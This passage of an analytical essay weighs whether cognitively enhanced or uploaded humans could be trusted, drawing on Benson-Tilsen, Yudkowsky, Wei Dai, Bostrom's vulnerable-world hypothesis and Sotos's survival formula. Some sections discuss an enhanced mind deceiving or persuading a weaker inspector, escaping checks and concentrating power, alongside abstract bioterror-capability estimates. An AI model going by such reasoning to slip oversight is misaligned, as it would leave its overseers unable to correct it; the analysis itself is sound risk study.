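Benson-Tilsen agrees with Persson and Savulescu that harming is easier than helping, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deeply and what to do afterwards. He argues that because doing great good takes more understanding than doing great harm, extra intelligence should help more with doing good.

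He adds that many good projects allow only one attempt. The United States, for example, can't try out dozens of governments to see which works best over a century. Benson-Tilsen believes that the first badly designed AGI would kill everyone, so its makers couldn't learn from the failure. People who want a good result therefore depend more on theory and foresight, which take intelligence, than people who only want to have a large effect and can usually keep trying until something works.

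This argument works best where people are already able to do the harm. If any competent biologist could make a plague, making biologists cleverer would add little to the danger and might add a lot to the defence. But suppose only a hundred people could design the plague and nobody could yet design the defence. An enhancement that enabled a million more people to design the plague, but nobody to design the defence, would be a disaster, even though the defence needs more ideas. So a moderate enhancement could be more dangerous than either none or a very large one.

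Benson-Tilsen concedes that giving people more power isn't always good. Some people sell cigarettes or leaded petrol, or work on making AI more capable, and with more power they could do more of it. He also considers it a valid worry that many of the extra clever people might go into AI research. He replies that a society which steers its cleverest people into dangerous work has a serious problem, and that fixing it will take a lot of intelligence. He adds that judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks too, and that even good values depend on understanding, which is close to Harris's view. But he doesn't show that society would fix the problem before the harm was done.

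He is more persuasive about AI researchers with ordinary motives. Most leaders of AI research don't want everyone to die, so they would want to stop if they understood that their work would cause this. A person who is very comfortable with exponential growth might be frightened by the first thousand cases of an epidemic. He thinks more intelligent researchers would likewise find the danger of AGI concrete. He accepts that very clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks this is harder to do about something that feels close and definite, since people rarely jump off a roof in the sincere belief that they can fly.

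This argument applies Harris's view of racism to AI. In both cases, better understanding is supposed to correct a false belief and so improve conduct. The argument depends on people not wanting the disaster. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, would respond to the same discovery by working harder to cause the disaster.

### A moral majority with better tools

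Benson-Tilsen argues that everyone else will restrain the people who want to cause harm or don't mind causing it. He says human societies usually work, for better or worse, by having strong moral majorities regulate those who deviate. If only a few people could get a powerful enhancement, a deviant minority might take control of it and escape regulation, or the few who had it might begin to deviate. Wide access would avoid this by strengthening the majority as well.

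He also expects widespread intelligence to make people richer, and richer people to behave better. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI. A richer society can also afford to monitor dangerous research, and its members have more time to care about others and the distant future. He cites the long-term trend towards longer lives, less war and more generous welfare, which he says could be due to industrial wealth.

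Majorities restrain some activities much better than others. A large AI project needs staff, money and a lot of computing equipment, so other people may notice it and object. The biologist alone in her automated laboratory needs very little that anyone could notice. A cleverer majority might invent better ways to detect her, but it would have to find her before she finished.

Benson-Tilsen himself says that most people don't want anyone to advance AI towards AGI, but that some people do it anyway. The majority might have trouble stopping them because it lacks ability, as his argument requires, or because it can't agree on what to do or can't control companies and foreign governments. More intelligence would help more directly with a lack of ability than with the other two problems.

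### Why Yudkowsky would start with people

Benson-Tilsen says he favours amplification partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky writes about AI risk and published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025. As Benson-Tilsen understands the plan, humanity would first delay AGI, and much more intelligent people would then solve the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue goals that humans would endorse.

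One alternative is to have AI systems solve that problem. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an essay in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against this on the grounds that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would have to be intelligent enough to be dangerous. Nobody has a set of known right answers for training a system to do only this work, or a way to check whether its proposed solution is safe. The essay presents making humans smarter as a more realistic way to pass the problem to a more intelligent mind.

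Yudkowsky advises humanity to back off from AGI and augment people, and not to expect a clever theory to save it. When someone asked how the augmented people would solve the problem, he declined to guide them, saying that any group that still needed his hints should wait and augment itself further.

The case for preferring enhanced people to AI systems is that a kind person's behaviour normally comes from caring about others. If an enhancement leaves most of the brain as it was, there is some reason to expect that caring to survive. Training can make an AI system produce helpful answers without showing why it produces them, and the cause may have nothing to do with caring about anyone.

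That advantage is real, but it applies most clearly to genetic selection, which produces a more or less ordinary human brain. It is much weaker for uploads, for the reasons Benson-Tilsen himself gives about value drift. Genetically selected children would also take about twenty years to grow up, so AGI would have to be delayed at least that long.

The plan is also in tension with the argument about moral majorities. A small group of brilliant researchers might be enough to solve alignment, and such a group would exist long before most of the population had similar abilities. Until then, its members would be the kind of minority that Benson-Tilsen warns might start to deviate.

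### Whether self-knowledge keeps values steady

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* claims that "value stability scales with introspection", and gives this as a reason to expect that enhanced people's values would not drift. AI developers struggle to control a system whose inner workings they can't follow, and the problem grows as the system becomes more capable than they are. People, however, have some access to their own minds. If enhancement improved their introspection along with their intelligence, they could notice changes in their values and correct them.

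Introspection here includes knowing how the brain produces rewards and which biases evolution has left in it. The essay accepts that most people are currently bad at keeping their values stable, particularly just after gaining power, but suggests that few have ever seriously tried.

The essay also describes how badly self-control can fail. A woman with epilepsy found that an electrode deep in her brain produced erotic pleasure, and she kept pressing its button until she neglected her obligations. Someone with depression may want to enjoy the things they used to enjoy but not know how. The essay predicts that most harmful changes under self-modification would be disabling in this way, and so not very dangerous to others. It names an exception, reduced empathy for outsiders, which would leave a person fully capable.

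Some of this is plausible, but the essay has no experiments showing that more introspective people drift less. The depressed person knows what has changed, so noticing a change is not enough to reverse it. The proposed technology is a brain implant connected to a digital model, and the essay acknowledges that it has no good answer yet to how one could greatly boost thinking while preserving introspection. Steady values can also be bad ones, and an extortionist with excellent self-knowledge might use it to suppress sympathy.

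Developers would therefore have to choose people carefully. The essay suggests looking for long careers spent helping others, strong introspection, good reports from close friends and relatives, and involuntary signs of empathy. It also proposes enhancing several people together, to reduce the risk of a single superintelligent person going "in some weird direction".

A commenter replies that the best evidence would be a record of keeping promises, especially those that required sacrifice and that the person expected no reward for keeping. As the person's mind grew, kindness without a specific commitment to the people who exist now could turn into something else, for instance a general wish to maximise happiness. The person might then replace everyone alive with beings who could be happier. A promise to protect existing people would rule this out, if the person kept it.

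The essay's author calls this a good point but still expects that a mind that grew from kindness wouldn't kill people, since killing isn't kind. He admits that he has no principled way to select for commitment, and that he knows of only one suitable person to start with, Yudkowsky.

The commenter's test is better than most, because someone who kept a promise even though it hurt them and they had no hope of reward was probably not just responding to outside checks. But the evidence still comes from ordinary life, where nobody has yet had to keep a promise to people they had far outgrown and who could do nothing if it was broken. The commenter recognises this difficulty and suggests changing the mind one small part at a time, while an earlier version inspects each change and undoes the bad ones. The commenter notes that this works much better if the enhanced version stays honest with the inspector.

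## The case that no greatly enhanced person should be trusted without checks

Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, argues that evidence from ordinary life has a more general weakness, because human values developed in a narrow range of situations and may produce bad or meaningless answers outside it. He calls the resulting dangers "human safety problems" because he thinks people share many of the faults that researchers worry about in AI systems.

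### Values outside their usual range

Dai sees no reason why human judgement should be free of two problems that affect machine learning systems. The first is distributional shift, where a system that recognises animals well in photographs may do badly with drawings because they differ from its training data. The second is that the system may fail on an adversarial example, an image altered slightly to fool it. The wiki page *Human safety problem* includes a quotation that compares a person to "a really badly designed AI" that has passed tests only on "a very narrow distribution of inputs".

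Dai came to believe that people behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations, and badly in many of the others. Even an AI system that faithfully served its users could push them out of that range by giving them power faster than their moral development could keep up, offering them pleasures more addictive than any video game, or presenting them with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. A greatly enhanced person could think up such an argument without help and then believe it.

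Dai imagines someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut the game down? Does saving it first help, even if the player never intends to resume it? Does it matter if the player can't save the creatures but could recreate them exactly from a random seed (a number that makes the program produce the same results again), or if identical creatures are already living in other copies of the game elsewhere in the galaxy? The player may even owe the creatures happier lives than they would have had naturally.

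Leaving the game on isn't automatically safe, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. One commenter suggested applying computer scientist Scott Aaronson's idea that deletion is wrong when it irreversibly destroys unique knowledge and experience. By that standard, the player could shut down a saved game if there was some chance of resuming it. Dai replied with a case of two isolated computers, each containing one creature, where one creature can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. Aaronson's idea seems to allow this, since the victim's knowledge was never available to anyone else. It also doesn't account for whether the creatures are happy or suffering, which Dai thinks probably matters, though he is very unsure about all of it.

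A kind and thoughtful player could therefore do something terrible without any change of character. An enhanced person might face such questions in real life and, in an afternoon, decide them for billions of creatures.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks the comparison with machine learning is weaker than it looks. Image recognition systems can fail on pictures almost identical to those they learned from, whereas human reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in. Dai accepts that people may reason their way to the right answers, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, but thinks this may be true only of the few who are especially good at reasoning.

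Shah has a point, since people whose ancestors lived in small bands mostly manage to live peacefully in cities of millions. But they adapted together over many generations, with laws and neighbours to correct them. A person who became vastly more capable in a year would have to adapt quickly and alone, without that correction.

Dai doesn't oppose enhancement itself. A questioner describes Dai's preferred plan as pausing AI development and enhancing human intelligence. Dai has also written that most people lack both the brainpower and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. Even if enhancement supplied the brainpower, they would still lack the tradition.

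### Gut feeling and reflection

Dai originally listed moral and philosophical reflection among the safety mechanisms that humans already have. A commenter, cousin_it, argued instead that reflection is the danger and that basic instincts protect against it. Someone may adopt a grand theory in which a whole class of people must die to bring about a golden age, but still feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong.

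Dai replied that gut feelings also come from a narrow range of experience, so nobody should rely on them in a case like the game. He later suggested treating instinct and reflection as checks on each other. When the two disagree, people feel confused, which at least gives them a reason to stop. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want, or people can be so sure of one that they ignore the other. Dai suggests that Nazism and cults succeeded partly by getting past this check.

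Cognitive enhancement would probably strengthen a person's reasoning but not their instincts. If their reasoning improved enormously, they might be able to explain away every qualm. Harris expects better thinking to correct bad feelings such as racial hatred, and it may well do so, but a person could also use it to reason themselves out of a justified horror of killing.

Dai also doubts that people who reflect together will end up with good values. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), his list of neglected problems, he describes human morality as often the result of status games that amplify random parts of what people value. An enhanced person surrounded by admirers might reflect for years and only become more extreme.

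### Training real people and consulting idealised ones

Shah hoped that developers could avoid human safety problems by training the people who supervise AI systems, for instance to be more cautious and less certain of their moral views. Dai answered that giving anyone so much power carries a high risk of corrupting them, and that it would be hard to find training that reliably prevents this. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but wasn't sure it was fatal.

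Dai had proposed relying on idealised humans instead. An idealised human might be an upload in a safe, familiar virtual environment, with other people for company. No powerful outsider could manipulate such a person, and they would face new situations only when they were ready. An AI system would take its final goal from what a group of these people would conclude after long reflection. Because simulating them would at first take too much computing power, the system would begin by learning from real people. It could stop relying on real people later, even if they had become corrupt by then.

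Shah objected that he would often trust people in a situation more than people who reason about it from a distance. The writer Christopher Hitchens considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique, then volunteered to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views. Shah then withdrew the objection.

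Christiano also pointed out that training supervisors doesn't address the whole problem. In the method he was developing, people first teach an AI system how to reason, and the system then helps a user get what the user really wants. Developers can choose and train the teachers, but they can't replace the user, whose values the system is meant to serve. For users, he suggested studying which pressures corrupt people's values, making potentially manipulative technologies safer by default, and giving very wise people more influence.

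A greatly enhanced person would be in the user's position, since their own values would decide what happened. But an enhancement programme could borrow the gradual pace of Dai's virtual environment by raising people's abilities in stages and giving them time to think before each new power. It would be harder to learn much from how they behaved in such a supportive environment, because it removes the pressures that bring out bad conduct. Someone could behave well in it for decades and still behave badly outside it.

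### When nobody can stop you

One critic of uploading argues that if people naturally served each other's interests, nobody would have needed to invent locks or the police. An upload would have human desires, but having human desires is very different from wanting what is good for other humans. The critic thinks wanting what is good for others is unusual enough to have its own name, love, and that even extremely good parents aren't completely selfless.

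On this view, most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, but they also behave well because the law constrains them and nobody is much more capable than everyone else. A greatly enhanced upload would escape both constraints. The critic says the police already fail to solve most crimes less serious than murder and would be hopeless against a suspect who could outthink the whole force.

Some writers go further and suggest that moral standing depends on power. *On safety of being a moral patient of ASI* hypothesises that people give moral consideration to those they see as potential threats. (A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, and ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.) *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* (2026) applies a similar idea to democracy. Elections used to indicate roughly who would win a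 civil war, so rulers had a reason to respect the result. If most people had no military value, the popular vote would matter only as far as the most powerful party cared about it.

It is hard to believe that people are kind only to those they need or fear. Parents care for babies who can't threaten anyone, and rich countries support many people whose work and military service the state doesn't need. But these examples come from societies where many other people would object if someone mistreated the weak. They also show that kindness between unequals is often a kind of control, as when a good owner loves a dog but decides where it lives and whether it may have puppies.

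### How a decent person could go wrong

Dai's 2025 list has an entry called "Power corrupts (or reveals)". He imagines that gaining power over space colonies or vast virtual worlds might change people's values or reveal a dismaying nature they had all along. Someone who has always wanted to dominate others but never had the chance may have a spotless record. They may not even know they have this desire, so neither interviews nor sincere introspection would find it.

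Value drift could change even a person who really was decent at the start. Dai once said that he would expect to want roughly the same things after becoming an accurate upload, and that an altruistic person should still be altruistic. Another participant agreed about the first minute after waking, as long as nobody had edited the mind. A third worried more about the 999,999th minute. If altruism depends on empathy, it might fade as the upload found it harder to relate to ordinary humans.

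Someone else compared this to the alphabet blocks he loved as a small child and later ignored, because he could picture every interesting arrangement in his head. Others answered that they didn't value people merely for being interesting. One thought that a person who remembered having been an insect would care far more about insects than people do now. But the same participant expected a tenfold increase in intelligence to give him incomprehensible values within hours, though he thought uploading alone would change little.

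These guesses suggest that moving a mind to a computer is less dangerous than what the upload does next. This assumes the copy is accurate, but Benson-Tilsen expects engineers to get the deep brain structures wrong.

People can also become controlling while their motives stay good. The critic of uploading thinks that even a very moral person with superhuman abilities would be in danger of becoming an autocrat who manages everyone's life. For example, an enhanced doctor could see exactly who will drink themselves to death and persuade any of them to stop. Each time she steps in, she saves a life. After a few years, she is also choosing people's jobs and marriages, and she is usually right. She still cares about them as much as before, so she would pass a test of her motives.

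Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) is unusually optimistic about one person ruling with the help of an obedient superintelligence. Herd thinks competing for power makes people worse, but most become better once they hold it securely. Past rulers often risked death or torture if they lost power, and needed their subjects' labour. They also received terrible advice. For example, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. Herd argues that a completely secure ruler with an honest superintelligent adviser would have none of these problems, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing.

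Herd expects good or very good results in 90 to 99% of cases. In his 2026 debate with cousin_it, which led to the essay, a critic replies that most rulers would never think to ask for help with their own moral growth, so even a perfect adviser does little for someone who is busy enjoying luxuries.

Herd is probably right that fear and bad advice explain much of the cruelty of past rulers. But his argument applies only to people whose power is both absolute and secure. Most enhanced people would have rivals, and by his own account that makes people worse. Even for the people most likely to gain secure power, he puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10%.

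### What uploading adds

An upload that could copy itself would not need other people. In the Manhattan Project, thousands of employees could have refused to help or warned someone. An upload could staff a similar project with its own copies. If it made a hundred copies and ran each a hundred times faster than a human brain, they would do ten thousand years of work in one year. They would also start with the same hidden motives and blind spots, so the whole team would probably miss a mistake that the original couldn't see.

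An upload's speed would give outsiders less time to react. If it ran at a hundred times normal speed, it would have more than eight years to prepare for the verdict in a case that took a court a month to hear. Drift would also seem sudden from outside, because the upload would live through 999,999 minutes, or nearly two years of experience, in about a week.

Self-editing could change how a person responds to every situation at once. The novelist R. Scott Bakker argues that people understand themselves and each other through quick shortcuts, which work only while minds stay much as they were when the shortcuts evolved. A new environment makes some of these shortcuts unreliable, but changing the mind itself could affect all of them. He wonders whether even letting everyone erase painful memories, which sounds harmless, might prove disastrous.

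The critic of uploading expects these advantages to produce a race that most uploads would also lose. Someone who uploaded early and reached an IQ of 1,000 would still be helpless against a person with Stalin's morals who reached 10,000. A virtual palace would not keep the winner happy, because dictators also want security, admiration and obedience, and rarely feel safe enough to retire. The critic therefore considers uploading without a solution to AI alignment more dangerous than AI itself.

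That conclusion depends on one upload getting far ahead. If thousands of uploads improved at about the same rate, they could restrain one another, much as people do now. But people who stayed biological would still be at the uploads' mercy.

### Safeguards and where they could fail

The commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* who proposed changing a mind in small, reversible steps listed other precautions. For example, anyone thinking of making copies should first study what goes wrong in democracies. The commenter also thinks building a new mind from scratch would be an extremely foolish way to improve oneself.

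Enhancing someone in small steps makes it easier to trace a problem to its cause. But a hundred changes, each too small for anyone to object to, can add up to a different person. And reversing a change to someone's mind doesn't undo what they did in the meantime, such as releasing a virus.

An earlier version of the person, kept as a judge, would be most useful against drift, since it remembers what the person used to care about. It would be much less useful against a hidden wish to dominate, which it would share, or against the controlling doctor, whose good intentions it would also share. It would also be less intelligent than the mind it was judging, and so easy to persuade or deceive. The commenter partly answers this with a chain, in which a very old version advises an intermediate one that can undo changes. This narrows each gap in understanding, but the final judgement still depends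 on every version in the chain being honest.

The commenter thinks some version of the person must be able to revise the whole arrangement, because fixed rules would eventually become "a stupid broken formality". That seems right for a mind that keeps learning, but a mind that had drifted could use the same freedom to dismiss its judge.

The commenter also suggests monitors and voting. Votes among copies of one person add little, for the same reason copies make poor colleagues. For society as a whole, the critic of uploading would give each original person one vote to share among their copies, so that nobody could gain a majority by copying themselves. But this helps only if the uploads obey election results. A stranger suggestion is to make the enhanced mind believe in a final reward or punishment. The commenter admits that the belief would basically have to be false. A mind that keeps getting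 cleverer seems likely to find that out.

For these reasons the critic wants checks that don't depend on the upload's cooperation. Governments might ban most copying and self-improvement, or allow them only to uploads who gave up their mental privacy or accepted changes to their motives. The critic thinks that once some people were more than about two or three times as intelligent as others, the only practical solution would be a legal system run by a well-aligned superintelligence at least twice as smart as the smartest upload.

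This reverses Yudkowsky's plan, in which enhanced people come first and solve alignment. If both he and the critic are right about the dangers, neither greatly enhanced people nor superintelligent AI can safely come first. Moderate enhancement might avoid this problem, because people only somewhat cleverer than today's best researchers would still need colleagues, and courts and police could still restrain them. They would have to solve alignment before anyone was enhanced much further.

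These precautions also take time. An upload that spent a month testing every change would fall behind one that tested nothing, so unless someone could enforce rules on everyone, the least careful person might well become the most powerful.

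## The case that widely spread power makes catastrophe likely

If many people hold the means to devastate a civilisation, the least careful of them can be dangerous without becoming the most powerful. Writers who start from this idea pay more attention to how many people hold that power than to the character of the typical person.

### Joy, Rees and a bet

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wide audience in *Wired* magazine. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) compared twentieth-century weapons with the technologies he expected in the twenty-first. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. Joy thought that knowledge would be enough to use genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, without large facilities or rare materials. He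 called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

He thought self-replication would greatly increase it. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a microbe or a self-copying machine keeps multiplying after its maker releases it, so it does some of the production and delivery that would otherwise take a team.

One of Joy's examples was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign. Joy remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. With the same grievances but training in molecular biology, he might have killed vastly more people.

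The astronomer Martin Rees, whose warning about village idiots Harris quotes, made a similar case in his 2003 book *Our Final Hour*. He gave humanity even odds of surviving the century, as Yetman (2026) notes in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*. Hennessy's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* quotes his account of betting $1,000 in 2002 that "bioerror or bioterror" would have killed a million people by 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack.

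The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side of Rees's bet in 2017, for $400. By then the bet was worded as a million "casualties" from a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, including "individual weirdos" with the mindset of people who write computer viruses. Pinker relied on the fact that bioterrorists had killed very few people in the past, such as the five killed by the anthrax letters of 2001.

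COVID-19 then killed far more than a million people, so the bet came to depend on where the virus came from. According to the science writer Ridley, the two men agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 named public health agencies had said a laboratory leak was more likely than not. In December 2024 Ridley, who believes the virus leaked, reported that none had, and that he expected Pinker to win. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) wrote of "my winning the bet", but added that this didn't resolve the scientific question. He had told Ridley that he put the chance of a leak at about 60%.

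Neither man seems to have announced a formal settlement since then, and the origin of the virus is still disputed. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* reported a poll in which superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) still favoured a natural origin.

Either way, the bet is weak evidence about lone attackers. If the virus did leak, it leaked by accident from a staffed institution. If it didn't, Rees was wrong about the date, but the number of people able to cause such a disaster could still be growing.

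### Easy nuclear weapons

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals or governing itself.

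His main illustration is the bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. In real life the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Suppose Szilard had also realised that anyone could build the bomb at home. If he asked other physicists to stop publishing, few would listen unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret.

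A government that believed him might close the university physics departments. Bostrom expects the expelled students to guess at the reason until some of them work it out, and then to share it to impress their friends. Scientists abroad would also discover the secret independently. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all glass and batteries, using informants, constant police raids and executions on the spot.

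In the more pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can make another bomb. If civilisation recovers, the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make sheet glass and generate electricity.

The story doesn't depend on people being worse than they are now. Most of the leaks come from curiosity, vanity, carelessness or honest disagreement, and only a few hundred people out of billions need to use a bomb for catastrophe to follow. The story is no evidence that such a technology exists to be discovered, but it makes it hard to credit human wisdom for avoiding this outcome after 1945, because fissile material turned out to be hard to make through no choice of ours.

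Bostrom calls this kind of danger a Type-1 vulnerability. It exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would probably devastate civilisation with it. The more damage a single use does, the harder the technology can be to use and still qualify. He gives three cases:

- Anyone can make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. This clearly qualifies, because hundreds of people would each destroy a city.
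- Five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. This might not qualify, because most cities would probably survive.
- The same five people need the same year, but they make a disease that can kill billions after one release. This qualifies, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

He notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

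Bostrom calls the current state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition". States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing something illegal, even if more than 99% of the population strongly opposes it. There is also no reliable way to solve global problems that need cooperation, especially when national security is at stake. People have a wide range of motives, with many acting largely out of self-interest and a few belonging to the apocalyptic residual.

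He infers from the diversity of human character that the residual exists. However reckless or self-defeating an action is, he thinks some fraction of people would take it, out of hatred, delusion, curiosity, a desire for revenge or a plan for extortion. He also expects more people to think of it once somebody has done it. The fraction of people who would act matters a great deal, but it can't be determined from this argument.

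Removing everyone with murderous motives would still leave Bostrom's other vulnerabilities. Ordinary leaders might start a nuclear war if whoever struck first was sure to win. Scientists might also destroy civilisation by mistake. The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 produced 15 megatons instead of the roughly 6 its designers had calculated, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

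### Sotos's formula

Sotos's 2017 paper puts the argument about numbers into a formula with two quantities. E is the number of capable actors, meaning independent people or groups with the means to end civilisation. P is the yearly trigger probability, meaning each actor's chance of using those means in a given year, on purpose or by accident.

The chance that one actor does nothing disastrous in a year is 1 − P. If the actors are independent, the chance that none of them does is that number multiplied by itself E times, or (1 − P)^E. To last y years, the civilisation has to be equally lucky every year, so its chance of survival is:

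C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The median survival time is the y at which this chance is one half. Taking logarithms gives y = ln(0.5) ÷ (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so the median is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P).

Suppose there are 10,000 capable actors, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of acting in a given year. The product of E and P is then one in a thousand, and the median time until one of them acts is about 700 years. The risk still reaches 1% after ten years and nearly 10% after a century.

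Suppose, as an illustration, that enhancement makes a hundred times as many people capable of causing a catastrophe but makes each of them ten times more reliable. The median time until a catastrophe then falls from about 700 years to about 70.

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) applies the formula to molecular biologists who know how to collapse civilisation. He assumes each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, which he thinks is probably too low. The table compares some of his cases with the two above.

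| Capable actors (E) | Yearly chance for each (P) | Median survival | Time until risk reaches 1% | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 700 years | 10 years | 90% |
| 1,000,000 (illustration) | 1 in 100 million | about 70 years | 1 year | 37% |
| 3,000 | 1 in a million | 231 years | just over 3 years | 74% |
| 30,000 | 1 in a million | 23 years | 4 months | 5% |
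| 180,000 | 1 in a million | under 4 years | 3 weeks | almost nil |

Sotos's 2021 paper is mainly about artificial superintelligence. He calculates that if 3,000 biologists can already end civilisation, adding a superintelligence that is no more likely to do so than any one of them shortens civilisation's median lifespan by only 28 days. He says the reasoning extends easily to other kinds of intelligence, so one enhanced biologist would also make little difference if she was as reliable as the rest.

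She would matter much more if she were unreliable. An actor who is a hundred times more likely to act than the others counts as about a hundred ordinary actors. Sotos says this conversion works as long as nobody's yearly chance of acting is above about 10%. The arithmetic is therefore no reason to worry less about one very dangerous person, whether enhanced or not.

### How many people are capable

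The formula is simple, but nobody knows the right value of E. As a rough guide, Sotos counted the author names on papers about genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. His 2017 paper reports 1,555,661 names, of which 179,765 appeared on five or more papers. In 2021 he used the smaller figure as a rough count of people with sophisticated knowledge of genetic techniques.

That probably greatly overstates the number of capable actors, because someone can publish five papers on wheat genes without being able to make a dangerous virus. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from an AI governance research centre, finds that technical barriers currently make virus attacks by lone actors very unlikely. These barriers include the difficulty of identifying a virus with epidemic potential and the specialised skills needed to synthesise it.

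The years since 2015 offer another check. If 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, it would have had about a 14% chance of surviving those 11 years. Either far fewer people are capable or each of them is much less likely to act. Survival so far is little evidence against a yearly chance of one in ten million, which would have given civilisation an 82% chance of lasting until now but a median survival time of less than 40 years.

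Sotos also considers people who could pay for the expertise. In 2021, 2,755 people and families had at least $1 billion each. If that was enough money, and each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ending civilisation, the median time until civilisation ended would be 251 years. If one of them had a 15% yearly chance instead, the median would be 4.2 years.

The cost is a guess, and a billionaire who hires a large staff gives many people the chance to refuse or warn the police. Enhancement and automation could remove that check. They could also raise E suddenly, because a tool that lets ordinary biologists do what only a few experts can do now would create many capable actors at once. Sotos thinks such software is a more urgent danger than superintelligence, partly because it needs to be good at only one thing.

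### Independence, success and change

Sotos assumes that the actors are independent. If five people have to work together, they count as one actor, and any of them might back out. Copies of an upload might also count as one actor if they would all make the same choice. When decisions are linked, there are fewer separate chances of disaster for the same average level of risk, so the formula is too pessimistic.

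Copycats matter in Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, where one attack destroys a city, it takes hundreds to devastate civilisation, and every attack gives other people the idea. They make no difference in Sotos's model, because the first attack ends the civilisation.

The formula also assumes that every attempt to use the technology succeeds. If only one attempt in ten worked and nothing else changed, the median time would be ten times longer, or about 7,000 years in the case with 10,000 actors. Failed attempts might alert governments, though they might also teach later attackers what to avoid.

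Success may even be impossible with some technologies. Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses computationally, thinks that physics and biology limit what a designed virus can do, and that it is unlikely to be both highly lethal and highly contagious (reported in Belshaw, 2026, *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*). If so, greater intelligence might not help much, since an enhanced designer would face the same limits. But a disease far less lethal than the worst known viruses could still kill 15% of the world's population, which would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation.

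The assumption that E and P stay constant matters even more. If the number of actors starts at the same 10,000 but doubles every ten years, and each one's yearly chance stays at one in ten million, the median time to catastrophe falls from about 700 years to about 56. If the number of actors stays at 10,000 and each one's yearly chance halves every ten years, the total risk over all future time is only about 1.4%.

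So a civilisation can survive indefinitely in this model if the danger shrinks fast enough. This is the best reply to anyone who reads Sotos's results as proof that collapse is inevitable. It also means that the order of enhancements matters, because if abilities spread quickly and reliability improves only later, most of the risk comes in the years between.

### A lasting trait or a yearly lottery

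Assuming a constant yearly chance of misuse means that every actor could misuse their power in any year, regardless of what they did in earlier years. This fits accidents fairly well, since a careful scientist may make a fatal mistake in any year. It fits deliberate destruction less well, because most people would presumably never do it, while a few might want to for most of their lives.

If each of the 10,000 actors has a career of 40 years, a yearly chance of one in ten million adds up to about one in 250,000 over a career. Suppose instead that one person in 250,000 will certainly act as soon as they have the means, and that nobody else ever will.

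There is then a 4% chance that at least one of the first 10,000 is such a person, and this risk comes as soon as they get the technology instead of being spread over 40 years. After that, about 250 new people a year replace those who retire, and the yearly risk is one in a thousand, as before. The median falls only from about 690 years to about 650, but the beginning is much more dangerous.

In the illustration with a million actors who are more reliable, the same change makes a bigger difference. The chance of disaster at the start is about 33%, and the median time to disaster falls from about 70 years to about 29.

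The long-term risk could be lower, though, if willingness to cause a catastrophe were a lasting trait, the actors never aged and nobody new joined them. A civilisation that survived the first few years would then have good reason to think that none of them was willing. If each actor instead had the same random chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the risk would never fall. A lasting trait would be reassuring in a closed group of uploads, except that their values might drift. Illness could also change someone who had been safe for decades. Sotos mentions John Nash, a mathematician who won a Nobel Prize for his work on economic behaviour and had severe schizophrenia.

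The difference also affects which precautions would help. If willingness is a lasting trait, a test that kept the technology from nine out of ten willing people would cut the expected number of attackers by 90%. No test of character could do that for accidents, because the people who will cause them aren't different beforehand. Reducing accidents requires safer equipment and a colleague who checks the work.

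### Cooper's 8,000 years

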